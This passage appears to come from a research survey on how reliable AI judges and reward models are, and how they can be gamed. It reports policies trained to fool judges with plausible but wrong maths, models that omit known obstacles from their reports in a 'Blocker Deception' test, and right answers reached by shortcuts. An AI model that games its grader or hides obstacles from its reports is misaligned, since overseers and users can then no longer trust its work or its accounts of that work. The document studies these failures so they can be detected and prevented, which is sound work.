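Even if neither size nor reasoning makes a judge safe, a better judge might still limit the damage. In an October 2026 experiment, reported in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer, and had to reply yes or no without reasoning first. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start of training, then tracked how the judge treated wrong answers as training continued.

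The table shows the results for the smaller policy. The second column shows the judge's skill before training, measured as the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Skill | False-positive rate, start and late in training | Policy's accuracy, start and step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.0% | 45% to 99% | 33% to 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 75.9% | 43% to 99% | 33% to 2% |
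| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.2% | 45% to 91% | 33% to 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82.9% | 27% to 89% | 33% to 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 28% to 76% | 33% to 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.4% | 27% to 86% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 16% to 47% | 33% to 33% |

Every judge accepted far more wrong answers after training, but the more skilful judges generally ended with lower false-positive rates. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the correlation between a judge's skill and how thoroughly the policy learned to fool it was −0.69. Size alone was a weaker predictor, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with false-positive rates of 47%, 76% and 89%.

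The best judge limited the harm but produced no benefit. No combination raised the policy's average accuracy by more than about four points at any point in training. To test whether the training method was responsible, Wang repeated it with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so its earlier failure to improve can be attributed to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from no change, so its flat accuracy under the best judge may be due more to the short training than to the judging.

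A developer watching the training run could easily have missed the failure, because the smaller policy's answers during training with the 3B Qwen judge went from 24% right to 39% right before falling back. During training, a policy picks its words partly at random, which causes mistakes. Training made its choices more consistent, so these partly random answers caught up with the answers it gives when it always picks the likeliest word, but the likeliest-word answers did not improve.

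Some researchers expect hacking to take longer the further the judge is ahead of the policy. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this, and both showed the opposite. In one, a 3B judge scored the 0.5B policy and a 7B judge scored the 1.5B policy. The 3B judge had the larger lead, but its false-positive rate rose halfway to 100% in about 26 steps, compared with 90 steps for the 7B judge. This suggests that the judge's own skill matters more than its lead. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, though, the data can't show whether skill or lead matters more.

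The question matters most when the judge is weaker than the policy. This experiment barely covers that case, because its only judge smaller than the policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Wang cites a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which weakening a judge that was already weaker than the policy sped up the hacking.

The wrong answers that fooled these judges were mostly ordinary solutions with a mistake in them. For example, the 7B judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. In the runs where Wang compared lengths, the answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and the others 183. The policies hadn't learned to add signs of effort to their solutions. Orderly working was enough to convince a judge that didn't check the arithmetic, and training shifted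 the policies towards errors that such a judge overlooks.

The task probably explains the contrast with the headings in Su's run. A solution to a school maths problem already consists of working, while a factual question needs only a name or a date, so a policy can add whatever else the judge rewards. Zhou's policy, which trained on its own judgments of school maths, also became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

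### Unreported obstacles in deployed models

All of these experiments used small policies, and most used weak judges. Companies that train the leading models use many kinds of reward at once and publish little about them, so outsiders can rarely trace a model's habits to a judge. One recent change in model behaviour does resemble what training against a judge could produce.

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour such as deception. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026),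 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews a summary of the card, according to which the models left out "known obstacles", so they had evidently encountered the obstacles before omitting them from their reports. OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

An agent can make unfinished work look finished by not mentioning an obstacle. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five files and one of them is missing. An honest agent summarises four and says the fifth is missing, while another writes a smooth summary that doesn't mention the problem. A judge who sees only the summary may well prefer the second one, because nothing in it points to a gap. GRPO would then reinforce the omission just as it reinforces a heading, and most strongly on tasks where the other attempts fail.

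Nobody, including OpenAI, has shown that training against a judge caused the omissions, and the test results show only what the models did. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, remarks in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, but this is one user's impression, not evidence of a cause.

Other explanations are possible. For example, OpenAI advertises that the new models need fewer output tokens, and training that favours short reports could lead them to omit bad news even if every judge were perfect. Telling these explanations apart would require training two copies of a model in the same way except for the judge. One judge would read only the final report, and the other would also see the trajectory, which records that the file was missing.

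## Correcting scores and auditing the judge

A developer who finds that a judge favours long or heavily formatted answers can still use its scores if they can estimate how much each feature adds to them. They can then subtract that amount and rank the models again. This correction doesn't stop the judge from making the same mistakes, so developers also need to test how it behaves when the worse answer looks better.

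### Ranking answers as if they had the same length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* introduced a widely used correction in 2024. AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers with a fixed set of baseline answers, also by GPT-4 Turbo. A model's score is its average chance of winning. The correction has three steps:

1. Collect the judge's verdicts on the models in the public ranking.
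2. Fit a regression that predicts the verdicts: log-odds of winning = model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction.
3. Set the length difference to zero, keep the other terms, and work out the average chance of winning again.

The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

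Suppose a model's own term is −0.5, φ is 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, its log-odds of winning are −0.5 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.11, which is a 53% chance. Removing the length term lowers the log-odds to −0.5, a 38% chance, so the model now looks clearly worse than the baseline instead of slightly better.

To test the correction, the researchers told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

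| Model | Original score, concise and detailed | Corrected score, concise and detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% and 64.3% | 41.9% and 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% and 24.4% | 18.2% and 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% and 24.6% | 23.0% and 23.2% |

Before the length correction, GPT-4 Turbo could beat its ordinary answers 64% of the time by writing more. The correction removed most of that advantage. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by giving more detail, though some of that gain may be deserved because a fuller answer can be better.

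The correction also raised the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). Arena's voters favour longer answers too, so the comparison suggests that the judge had valued length more than people do, but it doesn't show whether the highest-ranked models were right more often. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between language-model judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

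### Style control on the public arena

Chatbot Arena, now run by a company called Arena, corrects human votes for length and formatting in much the same way. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang report in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that the correction also changed the rankings on hard prompts, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first and Llama 3.1-405B up to third.

Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the site still uses style control in 2026, and the company has published the code under its former name, LMArena. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

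The ranking of search chatbots is an exception. Since August 2025, Arena has left style control off there by default, because style affects votes differently when chatbots search the web.

In an earlier analysis of about 7,000 search votes, Arena corrected for length, number of citations and types of source, which lowered the scores of all six top models and hardly changed the rest. Correcting for the number of citations alone left several models sharing the same rank. Since extra citations can come from wider searching, this correction may have removed credit for better research along with any unfair advantage.

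### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted the high ranking of one of them, Maverick, on the arena. The version that had earned the ranking was an "experimental" one that differed from the model people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gives the ranks:

| Version of Maverick | Rank |
|---|---|
| Experimental, no style control | 2nd |
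| Experimental, with style control | 5th |
| Released | 32nd |

The site published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, in which the model consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the site saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". He also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version to rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning.

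Style control moved the experimental model down three places, while the released model ranked 30 places below it. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable. The Decoder notes that scores on the site are often very close, so a small difference can move a model down many places. The tuning may also have improved the content of the answers as well as their look. Still, the ranks suggest that much of the gain from tuning came from qualities that style control didn't measure.

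Style control originally covered only length and formatting. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended it to emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but they warn that a positive tone may accompany better answers, which is the same problem as with length. Arena also changed its rules. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows only models that are generally available to the public onto the ranking. This rule addresses the specially tuned version directly, whatever features it used to win votes.

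### New ways to game a corrected score

A correction for length can itself be gamed. The AlpacaEval researchers cut a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters each, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The cut answers lost, but the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. This raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that limits the weight given to length reduced the gamed score to 12.2%, still more than three times the starting score. A simpler correction, which averages a model's results on its longer and shorter answers, was far easier to game, and the same trick raised its score by 40.8 points.

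The score can also change without such a crude trick. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the target length given to one small Llama 3 model, and the model's length-controlled score ranged from 23% to 29%.

In training, a policy can start exploiting a feature that the correction doesn't cover. If a developer removes the reward for length but the judge still gives points for headings, the policy can add headings to raise its score. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar switch when they blocked an exploited pattern.

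A scoring rule can also reward visible effort in a way that a list of style features would not reveal. Until September 2026, Arena's agent ranking scored how well a model responds to correction by counting only whether it fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Arena found that this gave models more chances to earn credit when they made more mistakes, and no credit for getting things right the first time. A score for recovering from failed commands had a similar flaw until October. Both scores now give credit for avoiding the error.

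It may be unclear what a judge's verdict depends on. Feuer and colleagues asked their judges for an overall verdict as well as marks for separate criteria, then tested how well the marks predicted the verdict. For GPT-4o-mini, the marks left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71% unexplained with reasoning and about 90% without. Some of this may be noise, since the researchers recorded a tie whenever they couldn't extract a verdict. Converting the verdicts into a ranking hid the problem, because the final ratings followed such a smooth pattern that the criteria appeared to explain almost all the variation in them.

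### Training the preference out of a reward model

A developer who trains their own reward model can try to remove its preference for effort signals. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, and the predicted chance that one answer beats the other depends on the difference between their scores. Ordinary pairs often differ in both correctness and effort signals, so they provide little basis for raising the weight on correctness (a) rather than the weight on effort signals (b).

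Matched pairs of answers can train a and b separately. If b = 1 and two equally wrong answers differ only by one extra heading, the reward model gives the one with the heading a 73% chance of winning. If the two are labeled equally good, or the plainer one is labeled better, training lowers b. It doesn't change a, because the answers don't differ in correctness. A pair with identical formatting, in which only one answer is right, trains only a.

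Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on extra training pairs designed to counteract the preferences they had measured. The average gap between how often the model and people chose the version with more of a given feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The share of pairs on which the model's choice differed from people's fell less, from 39.4% to 32.0%. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test for reward models, stayed about the same. Reducing a model's reliance on a misleading feature doesn't teach it what makes a response better, as Singhal and colleagues also found with their rebalanced WebGPT data.

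*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* describes another approach, which trains a reward model to predict length as well as quality so that developers can separate the two. People who use a commercial model as a judge can't do this because they don't have access to its training.

Retraining can also damage other skills. Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 human-labelled pairs from several benchmarks. Its accuracy on safety questions fell from 71.6% to 56.9%, while its accuracy on the other questions rose by only 2.5 points. They used a standard recipe without adjusting it, so more careful training might have avoided the loss.

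### Test sets that separate looks from correctness

Before trusting a corrected or retrained judge, a developer can test it on pairs of responses where the better one looks no better than the other, or looks worse. The main public test sets build these pairs in different ways.

In LLMBar's misleading pairs, the worse response looks better. JudgeBench takes hard questions with checkable answers and pairs a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model, so the two tend to look alike. RewardBench 2 covers areas such as factual accuracy, maths and precise instructions, and gives the judge one good response and usually three worse ones.

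RM-Bench has a right and a wrong answer to each question, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in three of them, and on these pairs the leading reward models of 2024 averaged 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing.

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran their 50 judges on the other three sets, treating each as a set of pairs. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second answer. They also measured how well a classifier could predict the right choice from length alone.

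| Test set | Judges' average accuracy | Accuracy from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | 45.6% | 80% |
| JudgeBench | 54.5% | 52% |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.4% | 96% |

Many of these judges are small, so the averages understate what the best commercial models can do. The last column matters for any judge, however strong. On RewardBench 2, a classifier that uses only length, and has learned from the benchmark's own labels whether to favor longer or shorter answers, chooses correctly 96% of the time. A judge could therefore score very well because of its length preference, or badly because it has the opposite one. JudgeBench largely avoids this problem. RM-Bench does too, because every style appears equally often among its right and wrong answers.

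Developers can also test a judge on their own failures, as Faros AI did by scoring patches that had passed no tests. Before using a judge in training, developers should also check how often the policy already writes the patterns that fool the judge, since this frequency predicts which pattern the policy exploits first.

### Good on average, poor at choosing

Developers often validate a judge by checking how well its scores correlate with trusted scores across many answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, March 2026) shows that this check can be misleading when the judge's job is to choose among several answers to one question.

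A judge might score two answers to an easy question, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question, with true qualities of 0.3 and 0.2. If it gives 85 to both answers to the easy question and 40 to both answers to the hard one, its scores have a correlation of 0.99 with true quality. The correlation is high because the scores distinguish the easy question from the hard one, but they are tied within each question, so they can't be used to choose the better answer to either.

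Landesberg tested a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers of broadly similar quality from Llama models. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from picking at random.

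A measure called recovery shows what this costs:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice)

The GPT-5 judge achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain over choosing at random, a share called its recovery. For example, if randomly chosen answers average 0.60 in quality and the best answers average 0.80, a judge with this recovery picks answers that average 0.642.

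Two things explain most of the gap. About three-quarters of the variation in the judge's scores was between questions, which doesn't help it choose among answers to the same question. The judge also used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, so it gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs.

Other judges showed the same gap on a sample of 500 questions:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same question | Recovery |
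|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 did much better than the other judges, so the problem isn't equally severe for all of them. The reference scores came with the data, and Landesberg used them as they were. They aren't ground truth, so a high recovery means only that a judge chose the answers those scores favoured.

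Easy comparisons can hide the weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each question, the GPT-5 judge's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although it had become no better at choosing among the other four answers. In a pilot that drew several answers from one model, as a best-of-n system would, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 questions, so the recovery figure is very uncertain.

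Correcting the scores did little to help. Landesberg adjusted several judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely, using answer length as an extra predictor. The overall correlation improved by 38% on average, but recovery rose by only 2.6 percentage points. Length broke many of the ties, but often in favour of the worse answer, and when choosing between two answers, the judges agreed with the reference scores 3.7 points less often than before. A developer who looked only at the overall correlation would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the correction.

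Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked better in some tests. On 7,000 pairs, it cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a stricter test with four answers and limited compute, comparing every pair did worse than scoring the answers separately.

Landesberg studied only selection, but the distinction should matter for training too. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, so the judge's ability to tell which questions are easy doesn't help train the policy.

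### Reading a verdict from the judge's activations

A judge that gives the wrong verdict may still contain the information needed for the right one. As a language model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations. In September 2026, Mukherjee and Sitaram recorded the activations of judges comparing answers. Without changing the judges, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human label from these activations.

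These are the results for LLMBar's misleading pairs, averaged over 50 judges where a judge is involved:

| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judge's stated verdict | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe | 84.6% |
| Probe, surface features removed | 68.6% |
| Probe, surface features removed, labels shuffled | 50.7% |

A probe that had only learned to prefer the shorter answer would reach 80%, so length could explain most of the increase from 45.6% to 84.6%. The researchers therefore removed everything in the activations that nine surface features could predict, including length, position, formatting and certain words. The probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% it reached with shuffled labels, a control that shows what the method would produce by chance. The probe beat this control for all 50 judges.

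So the activations do contain information about which answer is better, beyond the features the researchers measured, but much less than the headline figure suggests. The probe would still be wrong on almost a third of these pairs. The result also doesn't show that a judge identified the right answer but didn't use it. The probe learned from human labels how to combine the activations, and the judge may never have combined them that way.

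The researchers also edited the activations while the judges were running. Switching off a few components reduced the judges' position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen components. Removing the part of the activations that represents length eliminated the preference for longer answers. But the judges then agreed with people no more often than before. Similarly, the retrained reward models had lost a bias without becoming much more accurate.

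The probe helped most where appearance was misleading. Across eight benchmarks, its gain over the judge's verdict was closely related to how well length alone predicted the labels (rank correlation 0.90). On JudgeBench, where length barely predicts the labels, the probe was about as accurate as the averaged verdicts. It also gave no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored a single answer against a rubric. In those cases the judges may lack the knowledge, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

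Training a probe takes less compute than retraining a judge. In a test of six judges on four benchmarks, with 256 human labels for each method, the judges' verdicts were right 56.8% of the time. Telling the judges to ignore length and position raised this to 61.7%, and a probe reached 68.2%. But the probe needs labels from the kind of task it will be used on. A probe trained on other judges and applied to a new judge, without any of that judge's labels, raised accuracy by 8 points on LLMBar but lowered it slightly on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

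Mukherjee and Sitaram also used probes to label training data. A small model trained on a judge's own verdicts about LLMBar pairs chose the better answer in 46.3% of test pairs. One trained on the probe's labels reached 78.7%, close to the 82.5% of a model trained on human labels. The test had only 80 pairs. They also came from LLMBar, where the shorter answer usually wins, so the model trained on the probe's labels may have learned little more than to prefer short answers. The probe labelled a fixed set of answers, so the experiment didn't test whether a policy trained with the probe as its reward could learn to write answers that exploit the probe's weaknesses.

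## Making the judge check the work

A probe can only recover what a judge worked out while reading an answer. If the judge never did the calculation or saw the source, the developer has to make it do more of the checking. For a problem with a definite answer, the developer can have the judge solve it too.

### Answering before judging

Zhou tried making the judge check the work in an experiment where a small model, Qwen3-4B, judged its own answers to school maths questions. Training had already taught the model to get wrong answers past the judge. In each round of that training, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then learned to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the known ones,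 the gap between pass rate and accuracy didn't grow, so the judge's rewards had caused the inflation.

The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before, with tidy working and faulty arithmetic. They also fooled judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% to 91% |
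| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% to 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% to 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% to 77% |
| Panel of the first three, all of which must accept | 44% to 55% |

These figures come from the mildest of three training runs. Averaged over all three, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. A strict panel has limited benefit because its members tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the panel in the table would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. Using the panel as the training reward raised its false-positive rate from 41% to 73%. It also raised the share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, from 56% to 85%.

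Zhou then changed what the judge had to do. On a smaller set of 128 questions, the ordinary judge accepted 89% of wrong answers after training. Telling it to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure only lowered this to 71.9%. But when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which it could see throughout, it accepted 1.2%, or about one wrong answer. On the full test set, a judge that couldn't see the policy's answer until it had finished its own accepted 1.0% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

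Zhou concludes that seeing an answer biases the judge's own calculation towards it, and that committing to an answer first prevents this. Some of the improvement may simply come from the judge doing more work. In a repeat with a Gemma policy, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning mode turned on.

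The design also worked as a training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, which earned credit only if it matched the judge's. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward prevented the hacking but hardly changed the policy's accuracy on maths problems.

### How far a pass rate can drift from the truth

Zhou also derives a limit on how misleading the pass rate can become:

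pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou compares the gap after training with the limit implied by the policy's accuracy before training:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, school maths, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
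| 8B, school maths, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B, school maths, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The figures stay within the limit, but this is weak evidence for the theory. If accuracy and pass rate are measured at the same time, the limit only means that a judge can't pass more than 100% of answers. The table's version assumes that training doesn't make the policy less accurate, so it can fail. It would have failed in Wang's experiment, where one policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while its judge came to accept 99% of wrong answers. The resulting gap of about 95 points exceeds the limit of 67. The table does show that a policy that is usually wrong has far more to gain by fooling its judge than one that is usually right.

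### When the judge can't solve the problem

A judge that solves the problem first and accepts only answers that exactly match its own will pass a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. So its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate, which was 7% in Zhou's main test. But it will reject a right answer whenever it gets the problem wrong. If it can solve only 30% of the problems, it will reject about 70% of the right answers.

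The maths test was favourable because the policy had to answer without reasoning, while the judge could solve 93% of the problems. A developer with such a judge already has something close to an answer key. Judging is harder when the policy can do things its judge can't.

Zhou's programming experiment is closer to this case. For each of 120 problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. The table shows the gap between the share of picked programs that the judge accepted and the share that passed hidden tests.

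| Judge | Gap when it only reads the program | Gap when it answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 points | 63.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 points | 22.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 points |

Writing its own solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse, since most of its solutions were wrong. It helped the 8B judge, but a large gap remained, and the 14B judge did no better. Two correct programs can look quite different, so the judge can't check for an exact match with its own solution, and the limit on its false positives no longer holds.

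### What the judge has to see

A judge can't check an answer by solving the problem again if the answer depends on a document the judge doesn't have. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages, then replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, perhaps because declining to guess looks careful. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

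Kumar and colleagues tested whether giving a judge the source document helps more than using a better judge. They gave 1,100 claims to three judges whose list prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone. Guessing scores 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it, so the worst judge with the document beat the best one without it by almost 19 points.

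Feedback from a judge that lacks this material can also damage good work. In one test, a model revised its answers to instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required format. Its first drafts met 84% of the constraints, but its revisions after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions met only 70%. Telling the model to revise without feedback raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%. Few developers would hide the whole instruction from a judge, but Kumar and colleagues found nearly as much damage when the judge saw the user's request without the constraints. Uninformed feedback also made answers to factual questions worse, though on arithmetic the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

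Giving the judge more material doesn't always help. The same researchers had a judge look for errors in news summaries with different documents beside it:

| Judge also sees | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5% | 80% |
| A good summary written by a person | 55.2% | 85% |
| The article | 76.9% | 31% |
| The article and the good summary | 61.8% | 70% |

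Giving the judge a correct human summary along with the article undid most of the benefit of the article. Two good summaries can include different facts, and the judge seems to have treated facts missing from the human summary as errors, even when they were in the article. On questions with a single right answer, however, the reference answer helped more than the source. The judge reached 91.9% with the reference answer, 85.2% with the source and 64.5% with neither. The summary result comes from one judge and one data set, although it held up when the researchers repeated the runs with a reference.

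A similar problem appeared when Shah and colleagues gave judges a register of which internet standards had been replaced. The judges also had the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, so they could often work out a replacement without the register. The researchers deleted the replacement from the register for 24 answers that cited a replaced standard, so it listed the old standard as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 faults each judge caught.

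| Judge | No register | Faulty register | Faulty register, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment. In both studies, they relied on the material that was easiest to compare with the answer and neglected better evidence beside it. The warning restored most of the catches for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms that the register had prevented.

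Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge gave the right reason. This made little difference on the faulty citations, because the judges' reasons were nearly always right. It mattered much more on correct answers, where a developer who counted only flags would have mistaken some wrong objections for checking. With no register, Gemini objected to 22 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, but never gave as its reason that the standard was out of date. The judges also wrongly said that 6 to 9 of 48 older standards had been replaced, when a newer document had only amended them. In every case the two documents had nearly identical titles, so the judges may have taken the similarity as evidence that one had replaced the other.

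### What each check needs and misses

Developers can combine several checks, and the right combination depends on what they have available.

| Check | Needs | Main cost | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | One right answer, known in advance | Collecting the answers | Right answers reached by a guess or shortcut |
| Running the code | Tests and a safe place to run them | Writing good tests | Requirements that nobody tested |
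| Opening the cited source | Access to the source | Reading it for every claim | Sources that are wrong or out of date |
| Checking each step | Visible working and a judge that can follow it | Many judgments per answer | Valid steps that avoid the real difficulty |
| Rubric tied to evidence | Clear requirements and evidence for each | Writing the rubric | Anything the rubric leaves out |
| Answering first | A judge that can solve the problem | Solving every problem again | Mistakes that the judge shares |

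*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compares some of these methods. The table shows how often a Qwen3-4B judge picked the better of two answers in three parts of RewardBench, and how much compute it used relative to a plain prompt.

| Method | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| With a rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | About 1.3 |
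| With a reference answer | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5 to 2.5 |

Rubrics helped most with safety, where the right verdict depends on a policy that someone can write down. They did little for reasoning tasks, where the judge has to find a specific mistake that a general rubric can't list in advance. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat with every method, so these checks don't make a judge reliable if it is too weak to use them. The reference answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could be wrong, and the compute figures don't include generating them. Accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't guarantee that a judge is safe to use in training, since Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool judges that reasoned.

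Running a program is a much more reliable way to check it than reading it. In Zhou's programming test, three judges that only read the programs accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of the wrong ones, and 16% got past all three. When the 1.7B judge chose among 16 programs, 29% of its choices passed the hidden tests, only slightly more than the 27% for programs picked at random.

A judge can check an answer against its source without reading the whole source. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, and it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. With the full source, numbering the sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint cut false alarms to 2.88, and the judge missed hardly any more errors. A small model that only tests whether one statement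 follows from another did about as well as the language-model judge at finding errors, but it failed on summaries that paraphrased their source.

The same experiments show why a judge needs evidence as well as a rubric. The judge found more errors when it had the source, but not when it was given a clear list of requirements, although the list did remove an average of 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer. Even when a rubric requires support for every figure, the judge needs the source to check whether a particular figure has it.

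None of these checks shows that an agent used the material it cites, so Ma and colleagues altered search results to see whether the agent's verdict on them changed.

### Right answers by the wrong method

Comparing a solution with a known answer checks only the last line of the work. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how models reached their answers to hard science problems. They counted a solution as a shortcut if it replaced the step the problem was meant to test, for instance by guessing a formula and checking that it fits. Testing every case is acceptable when that is a proper way to solve the problem, but stopping at the first candidate that fits is not.

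They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and research-level problems in maths, physics and chemistry. A panel of up to three language models then looked for shortcuts without seeing the reference answers. These are the results for five of the eleven:

| Model | Correct | Correct without a shortcut | Share of correct answers that used a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% |
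| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% |

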